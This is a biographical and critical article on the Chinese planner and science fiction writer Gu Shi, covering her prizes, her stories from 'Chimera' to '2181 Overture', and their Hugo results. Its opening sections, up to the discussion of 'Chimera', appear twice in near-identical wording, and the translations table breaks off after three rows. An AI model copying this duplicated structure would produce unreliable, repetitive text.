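# Gu Shi: Urban Planner and Science Fiction Writer

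## Training as a planner and first stories, 2011 to 2016

Gu Shi (顾适, born in Beijing in 1985) is a Chinese urban planner and science fiction writer. She works at the China Academy of Urban Planning and Design ("the academy") in Beijing and has published fiction since 2011, most of it short. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Gu Shi* traces her reputation in English to one translated story, "Chimera" (2016). Future Science Fiction Digest's *Gu Shi* credits her stories with two Galaxy Awards and three Xingyun Awards. The Galaxy is China's oldest science fiction prize, and the Xingyun is a younger rival. China Daily's *Brilliant stars of Chinese science fiction writers* (2025) gives her original name as Gu Zongpei (顾宗培).

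### Work at the academy

Gu took a bachelor's degree in urban planning at Tongji University in Shanghai and then a master's at the academy, according to the university's *Tongji alumna GU Shi launches the first science fiction short-story collection* (2020). She stayed on and has been a researcher in the academy's Urban Design Institute since 2012, according to *Gu Shi*, a short biography from XPRIZE, an American foundation that runs technology competitions. By 2020 she was a senior urban planner.

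Urban design sits between planning and architecture. Planners decide where housing and factories go, and architects design individual buildings. Urban designers work on how tall a district's buildings may be, how its streets and squares connect, and where water and greenery run through it. At the academy, they design for particular cities and also write rules that designers elsewhere have to follow.

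A 2020 prize nomination illustrates the second kind of work. The Urban Planning Society of China (中国城市规划学会) published it in support of a project on the Measures for the Administration of Urban Design, the country's first national regulation on the subject, in force since June 2017. The academy led the drafting of the regulation, which was partly intended to stop Chinese cities from all coming to look the same. The housing ministry named 57 pilot cities, and the academy then led a review of their progress. By the nominators' own incomplete count, those cities had produced 1,581 urban designs, including 104 for whole cities and 1,288 for key districts or plots. They had also issued 108 sets of technical guidelines, which covered details such as billboards and night lighting. Academy staff applied the regulation in planning Xiong'an, the new city in Hebei province, in a scheme for controlling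 building heights in central Beijing, and in repairing the old town of Yan'an.

The nomination was written to win a prize, so its praise is weak evidence, but it does show the scale of the academy where Gu works. There is little public information about her own part in the academy's work. The nomination lists fifteen main contributors, eight of them from the academy, but not Gu Zongpei. Her biographies give her employer and rank but name no projects.

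### Magazines, prizes and first stories

In 2011, the most important magazine for a new Chinese science fiction writer was *Science Fiction World* (科幻世界), which dates from 1979 and is published in Chengdu. According to *China* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, a political campaign against "spiritual pollution" cut short a boom in the genre in 1983, and the magazine continued without its state funding. Its readership later peaked at 400,000, when the national university entrance examination happened to set an essay on memory transfer. The magazine runs the Galaxy Award (银河奖, Yinhe), which began in 1986 and has been annual since 1991. The Xingyun Award (星云奖), founded in 2010, is a separate prize for science fiction in Chinese, though the two are confused even in good reference works. *Xingyun* means "nebula", so English texts often call it the Chinese Nebula, but it has no connection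 with the American Nebula Award.

Gu had begun writing at university, starting with romance. According to Amazing Stories' *Review of “Chimera” by Gu Shi*, whose reviewer had spoken to her, she read many stories online and realised that the one she most wanted to read did not exist yet, so she started writing it herself. She later tried other genres, including mystery and science fiction.

XPRIZE lists *Super Nice*, *Science Fiction World*, *Mystery World* and *SF King* as the magazines that published Gu from 2011 on, without saying which came first, and Tongji University adds *New Science Fiction*. Besides "Chimera", her biographers single out "Memory of Time" and "Reflection" among her early stories. In 2014, three years after her first publication, she won the silver Xingyun Award for best new author. China Daily describes her stories of this period as influenced by Western science fiction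 and often built around a male lead, which "Chimera" very nearly had too.

### "Chimera"

*Science Fiction World* published "Chimera" in October 2015. An English version by S. Qiouyi Lu and Ken Liu followed in March 2016 in *Clarkesworld*, an American online magazine. Gu intends the title to refer both to the chimera of biology, a single animal made of cells from two different sources, and to the monster of Greek myth, which is part lion, part goat and part snake.

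The story has two plotlines, the first set in the near future. Tony, the son of the rock star Evan Lee, has a failing kidney. Evan turns to his ex-wife, a brilliant biologist who left them both soon after Tony was born. She creates a human-pig chimera that carries Tony's cells and grows a kidney for him, but it also grows his nervous system.

The ethical problem comes from the pig's nervous system. Most people would still consider a pig with a human kidney a pig, and taking the kidney raises no ethical question that killing pigs for meat doesn't. A pig with a boy's nerves is much harder to classify. Whatever in it can feel pain, or perhaps think, grew from Tony's own cells, so saving him means cutting into a creature that resembles him in the respect that made him worth saving. His mother has a serious defence, because her child is ill and no other person has to give up an organ. But uncertainty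 about whether the pig is a person is enough to support an objection.

The difficulty Gu describes is real. Cells placed in an early embryo can end up in many kinds of tissue, so a biologist who wants them to form only a kidney has to find a way to keep the cells out of the brain.

The second storyline is set more than a hundred years later. Luo Ming, a police officer, investigates a case involving a cultivated organ. The trail leads to Eden, a space vessel where something has gone wrong. Eden carries a giant chimera, which its keepers use repeatedly to grow organs for customers who want to live longer.

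The first storyline gives the best case for the technique, because a mother can use it to save her sick son. In the second, the boy is gone and the animal is still growing organs, now for people with a much weaker claim on it than his. Nobody in the first storyline chose that outcome. A reader who approved of the mother's experiment now needs a rule that would have allowed hers and forbidden Eden's. "Only in an emergency" is a weak rule, since every aging customer can claim that growing old is a slow emergency. Antonaros, in *Clarkesworld #114, March 2016*, reveals more of the connection between the storylines than Amazing Stories does. In his summary, Tony grows up under a different identity and becomes an investigator, and one case reveals who he really is. This would mean that the person investigating the organ trade owes his life to its first success.

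Gu keeps the mother at a distance. She is called only "she", and the viewpoint passes between Evan, Tony and Luo Ming without ever entering her head. Amazing Stories finds her cold and calculating in some scenes, confused and loving in others, and takes the experiment as an attempt to make amends for leaving. The story also allows a less charitable reading, that she is a gifted scientist and her son's illness gave her the chance to run the experiment she had always wanted to run. The reader can't settle which is right, because the only witnesses are three men with their own stake in her. I think this ambiguity is the best part of the story's design.

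## Training as a planner and first stories, 2011 to 2016

Gu Shi (顾适, born in Beijing in 1985) is a Chinese urban planner and science fiction writer. She works at the China Academy of Urban Planning and Design in Beijing and has published fiction, mostly short, since 2011. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Gu Shi* traces her reputation in English to one translated story, "Chimera" (2016). Future Science Fiction Digest's *Gu Shi* credits her stories with two Galaxy Awards, China's oldest science fiction prize, and three Xingyun Awards, a younger prize. China Daily's *Brilliant stars of Chinese science fiction writers* (2025) gives her original name as Gu Zongpei (顾宗培).

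### Work at the academy

Gu earned a bachelor's degree in urban planning at Tongji University in Shanghai and then a master's at the academy, according to the university's *Tongji alumna GU Shi launches the first science fiction short-story collection* (2020). She stayed at the academy and has been a researcher in its Urban Design Institute since 2012, according to *Gu Shi*, a short biography from XPRIZE, an American foundation that runs technology competitions. By 2020 she was a senior urban planner.

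Urban design sits between planning and architecture. Land-use planners decide where housing and factories go, and architects design individual buildings. Urban designers work out how tall a district's buildings may be, how its streets and squares connect, and where water and greenery run through it. At the academy, they design for particular cities and also write rules that designers elsewhere have to follow.

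In 2020 the Urban Planning Society of China, 中国城市规划学会, published a prize nomination for a project on the Measures for the Administration of Urban Design, the country's first national regulation on the subject, in force since June 2017. According to the nomination, the academy led the drafting and, after the housing ministry named 57 pilot cities, led a review of their progress. By the nominators' own incomplete count, those cities had produced 1,581 urban designs, including 104 for whole cities and 1,288 for key districts or plots, and had issued 108 sets of technical guidelines, which covered details down to billboards and night lighting. One aim of the regulation was to stop Chinese cities from all looking the same. Academy staff applied it in planning Xiong'an, the new city in Hebei province, in a scheme for controlling building heights in central Beijing, and in repairing the old town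 of Yan'an.

The nomination was written to win a prize, so its praise is weak evidence, but it does show the scale of the academy where Gu works. There is little public documentation of her own part in the academy's work. The nomination lists fifteen main contributors, eight of them from the academy, and Gu Zongpei is not among them. Her biographies give her employer and rank but name no projects.

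### Magazines, prizes and first stories

*Science Fiction World* (科幻世界), founded in 1979 and published in Chengdu, was the most important magazine for a Chinese science fiction writer starting out in 2011. According to *China* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, a political campaign against "spiritual pollution" cut short a boom in the genre in 1983, and the magazine carried on without its state funding. Its readership later peaked at 400,000, when the national university entrance examination happened to set an essay on memory transfer. The magazine runs the Galaxy Award (银河奖, Yinhe), which began in 1986 and became annual in 1991. The Xingyun Award (星云奖), founded in 2010, is a separate prize for science fiction in Chinese. *Xingyun* means "nebula", so English texts often call it the Chinese Nebula, though it has no connection with the American Nebula Award.

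Gu had begun writing at university, starting with romance. Amazing Stories' *Review of “Chimera” by Gu Shi*, by a reviewer who had spoken to her, says that after reading many stories online she realised the one she most wanted to read did not exist yet, so she began writing it herself. She later tried other genres, including mystery and science fiction.

XPRIZE lists *Super Nice*, *Science Fiction World*, *Mystery World* and *SF King* as the magazines that published Gu from 2011 on, without saying which came first, and Tongji University adds *New Science Fiction*. In 2014 she won the silver Xingyun Award for best new author. China Daily describes her early stories as influenced by Western science fiction and often built around a male lead, and "Chimera" very nearly had one as well.

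### "Chimera"

*Science Fiction World* published "Chimera" in October 2015. *Clarkesworld*, an American online magazine, published an English version by S. Qiouyi Lu and Ken Liu in March 2016. Gu uses "chimera" in both its biological sense, a single animal made of cells from two different sources, and its Greek mythological sense, a monster that is part lion, part goat and part snake.

The story has two plotlines, the first set in the near future. Tony, the son of a rock star named Evan Lee, needs a kidney. Evan asks for help from his ex-wife, a brilliant biologist who left them soon after Tony was born. She agrees and creates a human-pig chimera that carries Tony's cells and grows a kidney for him, but also grows his nervous system.

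The pig's human nervous system makes the operation ethically difficult. Most people would still consider a pig with a human kidney a pig, and taking the kidney raises no ethical questions beyond those raised by killing pigs for meat. It is much harder to say what a pig with a boy's nerves is. Whatever in that animal can feel pain, or perhaps think, grew from Tony's own cells, so saving him means cutting into a creature that resembles him in the respect that made him worth saving. His mother has a serious defence, because her child is ill and no other person has to give up an organ. But an objector only needs to show that nobody performing the operation can be certain the pig isn't a person.

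This difficulty exists in real biology. Cells placed in an early embryo can end up in many kinds of tissue, so a biologist who wants them to form only a kidney has to find a way to keep them out of the brain.

The other storyline is set more than a hundred years later. Luo Ming, a police officer, is investigating a case involving a cultivated organ, which leads to a spacecraft where something has gone wrong. It carries a giant chimera that its keepers use repeatedly to grow organs for customers who want to live longer.

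The first storyline presents the strongest case for the technique, in which a mother can use it to save her sick son. A century later, the animal is still growing organs, but for people with a much weaker claim on it than his. A reader who approved of the mother's experiment now has to find a rule that would have allowed it and forbidden the later trade. "Only in an emergency" is a weak rule, since any aging customer can claim that getting old is a slow emergency. Antonaros, in *Clarkesworld #114, March 2016*, reveals more of the plot than Amazing Stories does, saying that Tony grows up under a different identity, becomes an investigator, and has his real identity brought to light by one of his cases. If so, the person investigating the organ trade is alive because of its first success.

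Gu never names the mother, calling her only "she", and tells the story from the viewpoints of Evan, Tony and Luo Ming, so the reader never learns her thoughts directly. Amazing Stories describes her as cold and calculating in some scenes and confused and loving in others, and interprets the experiment as an attempt to make amends for leaving. A less charitable reading is that her son's illness gave a gifted scientist the chance to run an experiment she wanted to run anyway. This is hard to rule out because the reader sees her only through three men, each tied to her in some way.

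In Gu's first draft, the scientist was a man. Halfway through, she decided that this was a cliché and started again with a woman. Critics have since read her attention to the emotional toll of science as a specifically female response to a male-dominated genre, but The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that Gu has rejected this description. By early 2017, she had told an interviewer from Tencent that she saw little difference between the writing of men and women, and that being a woman had neither helped nor hurt her in science fiction.

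She also checked biological details with a friend in the field. In January 2017 the journal *Cell* published a paper on human-pig chimeras, and a reader brought it to her attention. She told the Amazing Stories reviewer that the sight of the chimera's eye had shocked her. The reviewer expected science to keep following the story, but the researchers had only grown early embryos with a very small share of human cells, which is a long way from a pig with a kidney ready for transplant.

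The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction compares "Chimera" with an earlier Chinese story about altered animals, Chi Shuchang's "Elephants With Their Trunks Removed" (1958), in which the marvel is a breed of pig as big as an elephant. Chi wrote for children, as nearly all Chinese science fiction writers did from 1949 until the 1980s. According to the critic Wu Dingbo, their stories typically had a cast made up mainly of scientists, a future close enough for the reader to live to see, a lesson in natural science, and a conflict resolved by the scientists' patriotism and optimism. Gu keeps the scientist, the near future and the biology lesson, but drops the optimism and, with it, the assumption that a successful experiment is a happy ending.

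Antonaros called "Chimera" the reason to buy that month's *Clarkesworld* and praised the way Gu titles each scene after a creature from Greek mythology. The review in Amazing Stories was even more favorable, though it was also an appeal for nominations for the Hugo Award, which members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on. The story was eligible in 2017 but was not a finalist.

In China, "Chimera" won the 2016 gold Xingyun Award for novellas, jointly with Zhang Ran's "When the Sun Goes Down". The award was significant because Chinese magazines had little room for novellas and the judges had given no gold in some years. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction mistakenly calls "Chimera" a Galaxy Award winner. That year's Galaxy Award for best novella went to Zhang Ran and Jiang Bo, and Gu won her first Galaxy later, for a different story.

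### Writing after hours

Gu remained a part-time writer. According to Tongji University, she worked as an urban planner by day and wrote about imaginary cities at night, completing more than 20 stories between 2011 and the spring of 2020. In early 2017 she was also working on her first novel, *The Reign of Eternal Delight*, an alternate history set at the court of the empress Wu Zetian.

Her situation is common in the field. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Chinese science fiction authors are often badly paid, and many rely more on day jobs or prize money than on book income. Investors arrived in the late 2010s, after Liu Cixin, author of *The Three-Body Problem*, had won a Hugo, but they were buying rights to sell overseas.

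In *Sci-Fi Takes on Climate Change*, a 2022 Asia Society podcast episode, Gu said that her stories "only sell maybe 10,000 copies", even though she was already an award-winning writer. She did not say whether this offhand estimate was for each book or for all of them together, but either would be small for a country of China's size. She thought foreigners were more interested in Chinese science fiction than the Chinese were, with Liu Cixin as the exception. She said that telling friends in China she writes science fiction is like telling them she likes to play football.

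## Two Galaxy Awards and a change of direction

Gu won her first Galaxy Award in November 2017 for the short story "Möbius Continuum" (莫比乌斯时空, 2016), and her second in 2019 for "The Brain Gambit" (赌脑), a novella written in 2018. "Möbius Continuum" has a male hero, no women and little that ties it to China. Foreign readers later asked Gu why her fiction had no women and no China in it. "The Brain Gambit", which she wrote after that, has a female lead and borrows its style from Chinese martial-arts fiction.

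### "Möbius Continuum"

Gu's story applies the idea of a Möbius strip to time. A Möbius strip is a strip of paper with a half twist and its ends glued together, which gives it only one side. After one lap along the middle, an ant reaches the spot where it began but on the opposite face of the paper, and it needs a second lap to return to its starting point.

Early on, a young man drives his car over a cliff. He and his enigmatic passenger survive, but he is paralysed from the neck down. The passenger urges him not to despair and to treat his injuries as an opportunity. With the help of a wise older man, who is apparently the passenger, he acquires an external robotic body. The accident turns out to be part of a time loop. The two devices work well together because the robotic body has already loosened the connection between where the man is and where he acts, and the loop then loosens his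 connection to a particular point in time.

*Clarkesworld* published S. Qiouyi Lu's English translation in September 2017, two months before the Galaxy ceremony. At least two reviewers were unimpressed. Hall (2018), in *“Möbius Continuum” by Gu Shi*, ranked the story among the weaker pieces in the issue. Hall had guessed the ending, found it too tidy, and didn't get a strong enough sense of the hero to care what happened to him. Wiltgren, in *Clarkesworld #132, September 2017*, thought the story was well written and well translated but had met its theme many times before, so its big revelation felt stale.

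Some of this is due to the loop structure. The story's end has to meet its beginning, and the more neatly the author joins them, the less room the hero has to do anything unexpected. Hall also accepted that the hero's vagueness served the theme, but still considered it a flaw in the story's construction.

Wiltgren's objection has more to do with the story's origins. According to RADII's *Femininity and Chinese Identity*, a profile from an English-language site about Chinese culture, Gu was still imitating classic Western science fiction when she wrote it. The American magazine was therefore translating a kind of story that many of its readers had grown up with. Two reviews are a small sample, but the story might understandably have seemed fresher in Chengdu than in English.

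Gu Shi shared that year's Galaxy Award for best short story with He Xi's "Life" and Xia Jia's "Iron Moon". He Xi is one of four male writers known in China as the "Four Heavenly Kings" of Chinese science fiction, and Xia Jia is a woman and a prominent scholar of the genre. In *The Evolution of Nüwa*, Wang (2021) estimates that eight or nine out of ten lectures on Chinese science fiction, or lists of its representative authors, begin with men. Women such as Xia Jia come up later, if at all. A lack of prizes can't fully explain this, since Zhao Haihong and Ling Chen, two of the other women Wang mentions, won Galaxy Awards for stories they published in the 1990s.

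### The readers' question

According to China Daily, one foreign woman then asked Gu why her stories contained neither women nor China. RADII instead describes several readers, some of whom asked about the missing women and others about the missing "Chineseness". Both accounts date from 2025, about eight years after the event. China Daily places the woman's question in 2017, after the story had won its award and appeared in English. If that order is right, she must have asked it in the last weeks of the year.

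The question was fair to "Möbius Continuum" but less fair to Gu's work as a whole, because the plot of "Chimera", already available in English by then, depends on the decisions of a woman scientist.

Gu first answered that people should judge a text without regard to its author's sex, which matches what she had told Tencent early in 2017. The principle is respectable, but it doesn't answer the reader's question, which was about the characters. Someone who knows nothing about an author can still notice that everyone in the story is a man.

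She later gave up the principle. According to RADII, she had chosen male heroes out of habit, because most of the science fiction her generation read consisted of Western novels from the 1970s and 1980s, with male leads and few women. That is a serious problem for her first answer. Ignoring the author's sex is meant to prevent prejudice in readers, but it would not remove the prejudice her writing had already picked up from those books.

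RADII's explanation reflects which books reached young Chinese readers more than what Western authors were writing. Ursula K. Le Guin, Joanna Russ and Octavia Butler were all publishing in the 1970s. Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* came out in 1985, and Gu now cites it as an example of fiction that changed how people see real events.

China Daily calls the reader's question a turning point, after which Gu began to write consciously as a Chinese woman and to replace stock female roles with women as she imagined them herself. The change was probably more gradual. She had already rejected a male scientist for "Chimera" as a cliché, and she was working on her novel about the court of Wu Zetian, the only woman to rule China as emperor in her own name, months before "Möbius Continuum" appeared in English. The question may still have been important because it turned an occasional choice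 into a deliberate policy.

### "The Brain Gambit"

The Chinese title, 赌脑, means "betting on brains", and some English sources call the story "Betting on the Brain". The title differs by one character from 赌石, "betting on stones", the jade trade's name for buying rough, uncut stones. The buyer studies the crust, pays, and only then finds out whether there is good jade inside.

In Gu's novella, the goods are brains that hold memories. The title suggests that the trade is a gamble because buyers can't go through the memories before paying. It is also more disturbing than the jade trade. If memories are a large part of what makes someone who they are, a dealer in brains is at least close to dealing in people, and the price depends on how interesting or useful a stranger's life was.

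"Möbius Continuum" takes a related idea in the other direction. Its hero loses the use of his body, and technology gives him another so that he can go on acting as himself. In "The Brain Gambit," by contrast, people can own other people's brains, and memories are for sale.

China Daily describes the novella as having the cadence of martial-arts fiction and the feel of a stage play. Martial-arts fiction, or *wuxia* (武侠), is the Chinese tradition of stories about wandering fighters who live by a code of honour and mostly outside the law. Its characters tend to size each other up in conversation before anyone draws a sword, and a stranger's identity is often at stake. This suits a plot about gambling, where players also watch each other and hide what they know. It also fits well with the form of a play, which relies mostly on talk and on people entering and leaving a confined space.

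Her style is also part of the answer to the foreign readers' question. Gu brought China into her fiction through rhythm and form rather than a Beijing setting or Chinese names, and rhythm and form are harder to borrow from a translated American novel. RADII dates this part of the change later, to "City of Choice" (2023), where Gu draws directly on Chinese legend. Both dates can be right if the style came first and the mythology followed.

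"The Brain Gambit" begins with a man, Lin Yan, as its lead and then shifts to a woman, Mu Yanran. Gu starts with the kind of hero that readers would have expected from her earlier work, then moves him aside. China Daily places her more powerful female characters in the stories that followed, so the novella is best understood as a transitional work between her earlier male leads and those women.

It won the Galaxy for best novella outright, in a year when three stories tied for best short story.

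### Two positions on writing as a woman

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction reports that Gu rejects the "female" reading of her work. This seems to contradict the 2025 profiles, in which she sets out to write as a woman.

The encyclopedia gives no date or source for the denial, but she must have made it by 12 September 2022, when the entry was last updated. The closest dated statement is in the Tencent interview of early 2017, before the foreign readers' question. If the denial comes from that interview or something like it, she later changed her mind after hearing a good objection. But the evidence doesn't rule out a later denial.

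Even a denial from 2022 would be consistent with Gu's later position, because the critics were interpreting her early stories, while her change of mind concerned what she would write next. Her later account also supports the denial. If she was copying male-led Western novels in those years, her early stories are unlikely to be a revolt against male science fiction. The critics also noticed her interest in the emotional toll of science, but this doesn't have to be explained by her being a woman. H. G. Wells's *The Island of Doctor Moreau* shows the same interest.

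### Award record

Gu won two Galaxy Awards between 2016 and 2023, for "Möbius Continuum" and "The Brain Gambit". "Chimera" won a Xingyun Award, as XPRIZE notes.

| Year | Work | Prize | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Given to Gu as an author | Xingyun, silver | Best new author |
| 2016 | "Chimera" | Xingyun, gold (shared) | Best novella |
| 2017 | "Möbius Continuum" | Galaxy (shared) | Best short story |
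| 2019 | "The Brain Gambit" | Galaxy | Best novella |
| 2021 | "Introduction to 2181 Overture, Second Edition" | Xingyun, gold | Best short story |
| By August 2023 | "Introduction to 2181 Overture, Second Edition" | Diaoyucheng (first awards) | Best short story |
| 2024 or 2025 | *2181 Overture* (collection) | New Star Press award | Unknown |

Writing Chinese's *August 2023* (2023), a book-club page at the University of Leeds, is the source for the two prizes won by "Introduction to 2181 Overture, Second Edition", which was later a Hugo finalist. According to File 770's *2021 Xingyun Awards for Chinese Science Fiction*, that year's Xingyun ceremony took place in Chongqing on 23 October 2021.

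Biographies usually credit Gu with three Xingyun Awards, but there are three in the table only if the silver is counted. In 2021, at least, the organisers gave gold to the winner in the novel and novella categories and silver to the other finalists. If they did the same in 2014, her silver was closer to a shortlisting than a win, and "two golds and a silver" would be more informative than "three awards".

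Gu seems to have won no further Galaxy or Xingyun awards between August 2023 and April 2025, since RADII gives the same totals as Writing Chinese. Only the New Star Press award clearly belongs to this later period, because it honours a collection published in 2024. China Daily also lists a Macao International Science Fiction Award and a Science Fiction Planet Award, but doesn't say when she won them or for what.

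### The first collection

Gu published her first book, the story collection *Möbius Continuum*, in 2020, nine years after her first magazine story. The title story, not the book, won an award, although RADII calls the book an award-winning novel in a photo caption.

The title story and her other prize-winning fiction of the 2010s are about what remains of a person when technology separates the parts. In "Chimera", a boy's nerves grow inside an animal. In "Möbius Continuum", a paralysed man acts through a machine, and in "The Brain Gambit", strangers bid for someone else's memories. Time is the other recurring subject, in the title story's loop and, judging by its name, in the earlier "Memory of Time". By 2020 Gu had spent more than two years moving away from fiction like "Möbius Continuum", but it was still her best-known story, and she named the collection after it.

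## "2181 Overture", translation and editing

Gu's first collection also included a new story, "Introduction to 2181 Overture, Second Edition" (〈2181序曲〉再版导言), which did better abroad than the title piece. It reached the Hugo shortlist in 2024, and Gu named her second collection after it the same year. All sixteen of the story's named characters are women, a thorough response to the readers who had questioned her in 2017.

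### The story

*Introduction to 2181 Overture, Second Edition* (Gu, 2023) imitates the preface to an imaginary work of journalism, a history of cryosleep, the practice of being frozen to wake years later. Dong Lu, a biologist, signs the preface in January 2089. She slept through a Yellowstone supervolcano eruption that left only a billion people alive, and woke in one of the four cryosleep cities that survived out of thirty-nine.

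The Polish science fiction writer Stanisław Lem had already used this form in *Imaginary Magnitude* (1973), a book of introductions to nonexistent works. The form suits Gu's subject because a preface writer can cover ten years in a sentence and then quote one person at length. But readers have to tell sixteen people apart, though most of them appear only in quotation.

Cryosleep starts out as medicine. Researchers freeze and revive mice and monkeys, and five years later Switzerland lets terminally ill patients use the technique to wait for better drugs. Many of them recover, and rich people take an interest. Investors pay for an underground city of sleepers in Bern, the price drops, and healthy people start buying trips to the future for roughly the cost of emigrating. Dong compares this to travelling from Beijing to Paris.

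Tang Zhu, who runs a media company, notices that sleepers, unlike emigrants, can't go back if they fail. "Time migration" therefore sounds to her like a product for losers, so she sells it as "time stock" instead. She tells people that when house prices are about to fall for fifteen years, they should sell their homes, put the money in gold, sleep through the slump and buy at the bottom. This can only work for a minority, because others have to stay awake to buy the houses, guard the gold and revive the economy. Tang never buys a pod herself. She founds the insurance company that looks after sleepers' property and becomes one of the richest businesswomen of her generation.

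Li Zixuan is the first healthy person to ask for a cryosleep pod in Bern. Before she can enter it, she has to divorce her husband, give up custody of her daughter, who is barely three, and hand part of her property to an insurer to cover child support. Her parents release her from her legal duty to support them. Zheng Yinuo, a researcher working on China's cryosleep law, helps with the paperwork because she needs a test case to work out whether a sleeper stays married, whether she can inherit, and who may wake her against her will. Then Zheng watches the little girl in the courtroom and decides that Li's family signed only because they loved her and couldn't refuse. She resigns and becomes a lawyer for the families of sleepers.

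Zheng objects that Li's freedom burdens people who had no good way to say no, even though every signature in her file is voluntary. This is a stronger objection than calling cryosleep unnatural.

By the 2060s people routinely leave spouses, children and parents behind, and those who stay are called "the leftovers". Some stay by choice, like Mi Mo, whose twin sister has gone. She is happy in the present and can't see why anyone would hurry it along. Others had no say. Qi Suran's parents asked whether she wanted to come with them, and she said yes, but they left without her. At nineteen she goes to prison for breaking into a cryosleep city to wake them and ask why. Shu Lan signed her home over to her daughter, who sold it to pay for forty years' sleep, and now Shu's pension won't cover her rent. Dong assumes that Shu lost her lawsuit to have the daughter woken, because the first person to force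 a revival was a mother with political influence.

Man Ge, the architect whom the mother woke, makes the story's most uncompromising case for cryosleep. Her machine for printing whole cities on other worlds needed fifteen more years to produce results, and she didn't want to spend that much of her working life waiting. Gu gives her a serious argument, then has her add that most people's lives are worthless.

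Biology limits how long freezing can extend a life. Cindy Xinyi Wen, an American researcher, finds that frozen animals die of cancer once their total lifespan, asleep and awake, passes about twice the natural one. She calls this the √4 conjecture. The diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 is √2, and that of a cube is √3. With time as a fourth dimension, the diagonal becomes √4, or 2. There is no geometric reason for a diagonal to set a lifespan, and Wen admits that she can't explain the match.

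People can stay in cryosleep for only about 150 years, far too little for a nine-hundred-year voyage to another star. The crew will have to live and raise children on board, and Lu Qing, the project's sociologist, can't work out how to stop their descendants from going to war. A science fiction writer named Gu Shi suggests sending only women, with frozen sperm and embryo selection, and having no boys until the ship nears its destination. Forty years into the voyage, with 860 left, the crew reports that all is well.

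The last chapter of the imaginary book comes closest to Gu's work as a planner. Before settlers land on Titan, Saturn's largest moon, researchers upload recordings of everything the passengers have seen, heard, said and done, and simulate the future city up to 2181 under different rules. One team tries compulsory cryosleep. Engineers, for example, would build a power plant and then sleep until the city needed them again, which would save food and oxygen. However the researchers adjust the settings, the simulated settlers fight this to the death, led by a simulated Man Ge. She asks whether the city would put away the old, the disabled and its political opponents next. When the team makes cryosleep voluntary, under three percent choose it, though sixty percent of the settlers had done so before. A planner could take this as a warning against treating residents as a resource to schedule. Gu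 doesn't address whether the simulated settlers are people, a surprising omission from the writer of "The Brain Gambit".

Dong explains only at the end that the author of the book, Fang Miao, is her daughter. Fang developed lung cancer at twenty and became the first terminally ill patient to go into cryosleep and wake up. The cancer kept coming back, so she was awake only for short spells. She wrote the book during them over almost fifty years and then disappeared.

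This undermines Dong's earlier praise for the author's impartiality. Li was Dong's intern and Wen was her co-author, and Fang met both through her mother. Dong believes the small girl in the courtroom has the look Fang had at fifteen, when Dong left for a job in Bern. "Chimera" also has a gifted biologist who leaves her child, but the reader sees her only through men. In this story, Dong speaks for herself. Fang remarks that people always search a successful woman scientist's life for the womanly duty she neglected, but Gu complicates the remark by having Dong actually leave.

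Broken Engines' *A confusing novelette* (2024), a reader's blog review, gave the story two stars out of five and called the mother-daughter plot "tacked on". It is fair to call the story confusing, but the family plot is hardly an afterthought, because in the third paragraph Dong is already mourning the person who signed the cryosleep agreement beside her. Another writer told the American magazine Lightspeed that Gu's all-women cast had inspired "A Record of Lost Time", a story whose narrators the writer imagined as women or nonbinary.

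### The Hugo shortlist

*Clarkesworld* published Emily Jin's translation in issue 197 (February 2023), in partnership with Storycom, a Chinese company that promotes the country's science fiction abroad. Some bibliographies date the issue to January 2023, but the magazine is monthly and its January 2022 issue was number 184, so number 197 was the February issue.

The Hugo Awards normally consider work from the previous year, but a translated work becomes eligible again after its first publication in English. "2181 Overture", a Chinese story from 2020, could therefore compete in 2024. It had won its Chinese prizes as a short story, but the Hugos classed it as a novelette because of its length.

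The Hugo Awards' *2024 Hugo Awards* (2024) lists Naomi Kritzer's "The Year Without Sunshine" as the winner and Gu among the five other finalists. Gu came sixth. Voters rank the finalists, and the counters repeatedly eliminate the one with the fewest votes and transfer its ballots to the voters' next choices. According to Glasgow 2024's *2024 Hugo Voting Statistics* (2024), Gu's story received 188 of the 1,587 first preferences and was eliminated first. Kritzer's story had 462, but the other four were much closer to Gu's, with 201 to 257. Voters can also rank "No Award" above a finalist they think unworthy, and in the deciding count for sixth place they preferred Gu's story to "No Award" by 947 to 97.

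Forty-three people nominated Gu's story. Hai Ya's "The Far North" had by far the most nominations, 252, but Hai Ya declined to stand. Gu's story was already fifth on points before that withdrawal, so it would have made the ballot of six anyway.

A general lack of interest in Chinese fiction doesn't seem to explain her result. In the novella category, Wang Jinkang's "Seeds of Mercury" received 881 first-preference votes, the most of any finalist, though it fell to third after votes were redistributed. He Xi's novella received 69.

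### The collection

Zhejiang Literature & Art Publishing House published the collection *2181 Overture* in 2024. It has the same title as the book Fang Miao writes in the story. The World of Chinese's *Seven Chinese Sci-Fi Writers You Should Be Reading in 2026* (2026) describes the collection's eight stories as centred on women, AI ethics and future cities. Douban, a Chinese site where readers rate books and films, included the collection in its 2024 annual book list.

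RADII credits Gu with balancing Chinese identity and wider appeal in the collection. It quotes students at New York University who said her stories "could happen in Beijing but also in New York". Their comment alone could describe "Möbius Continuum", which has almost nothing of Beijing in it.

Some critics were less happy with "Chronicle of Deicide" (RADII calls it "Killing the God"), a story in the collection. Its two leads have supernatural powers that let them change sex, and Gu keeps their gender unclear in the early chapters. She drew on Chinese mythology, and her gods can still bear children. The critics argued that this preserved traditional gender roles and division of labour.

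Pregnancy alone doesn't prove their point. If either partner can become female, either could carry the child, so the tradition survives only if the same partner always does, or if whoever carries the child also stays home to raise it. Critics made a related objection to Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Left Hand of Darkness* (1969), a novel about people who can each become a mother or a father. They complained that she called these people "he" and mostly showed them in men's roles. Le Guin defended herself at first but came to agree.

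Gu replied that each work can address only certain themes, and that dwelling on what she hadn't challenged would hold her back. This is a good answer to anyone who wants one story to cover everything, but it works less well here because the critics objected to something she had put in, and gender was one of her chosen themes.

### Translations

Ken Liu, the American writer who translated *The Three-Body Problem*, worked on five of the eleven stories below. He lists a sixth, "To the Other Shore", as forthcoming. *Clarkesworld* published four of the eleven, and three others appeared in projects about oceans or climate change, subjects related to Gu's profession.

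| Year | Title | Translator | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | "Chimera" | S. Qiouyi Lu and Ken Liu | *Clarkesworld* |
| 2017 | "Möbius Continuum" | S. Qiouyi Lu | *Clarkesworld* |
| 2019 | "Reflection" | Ken Liu | *Broken Stars* |
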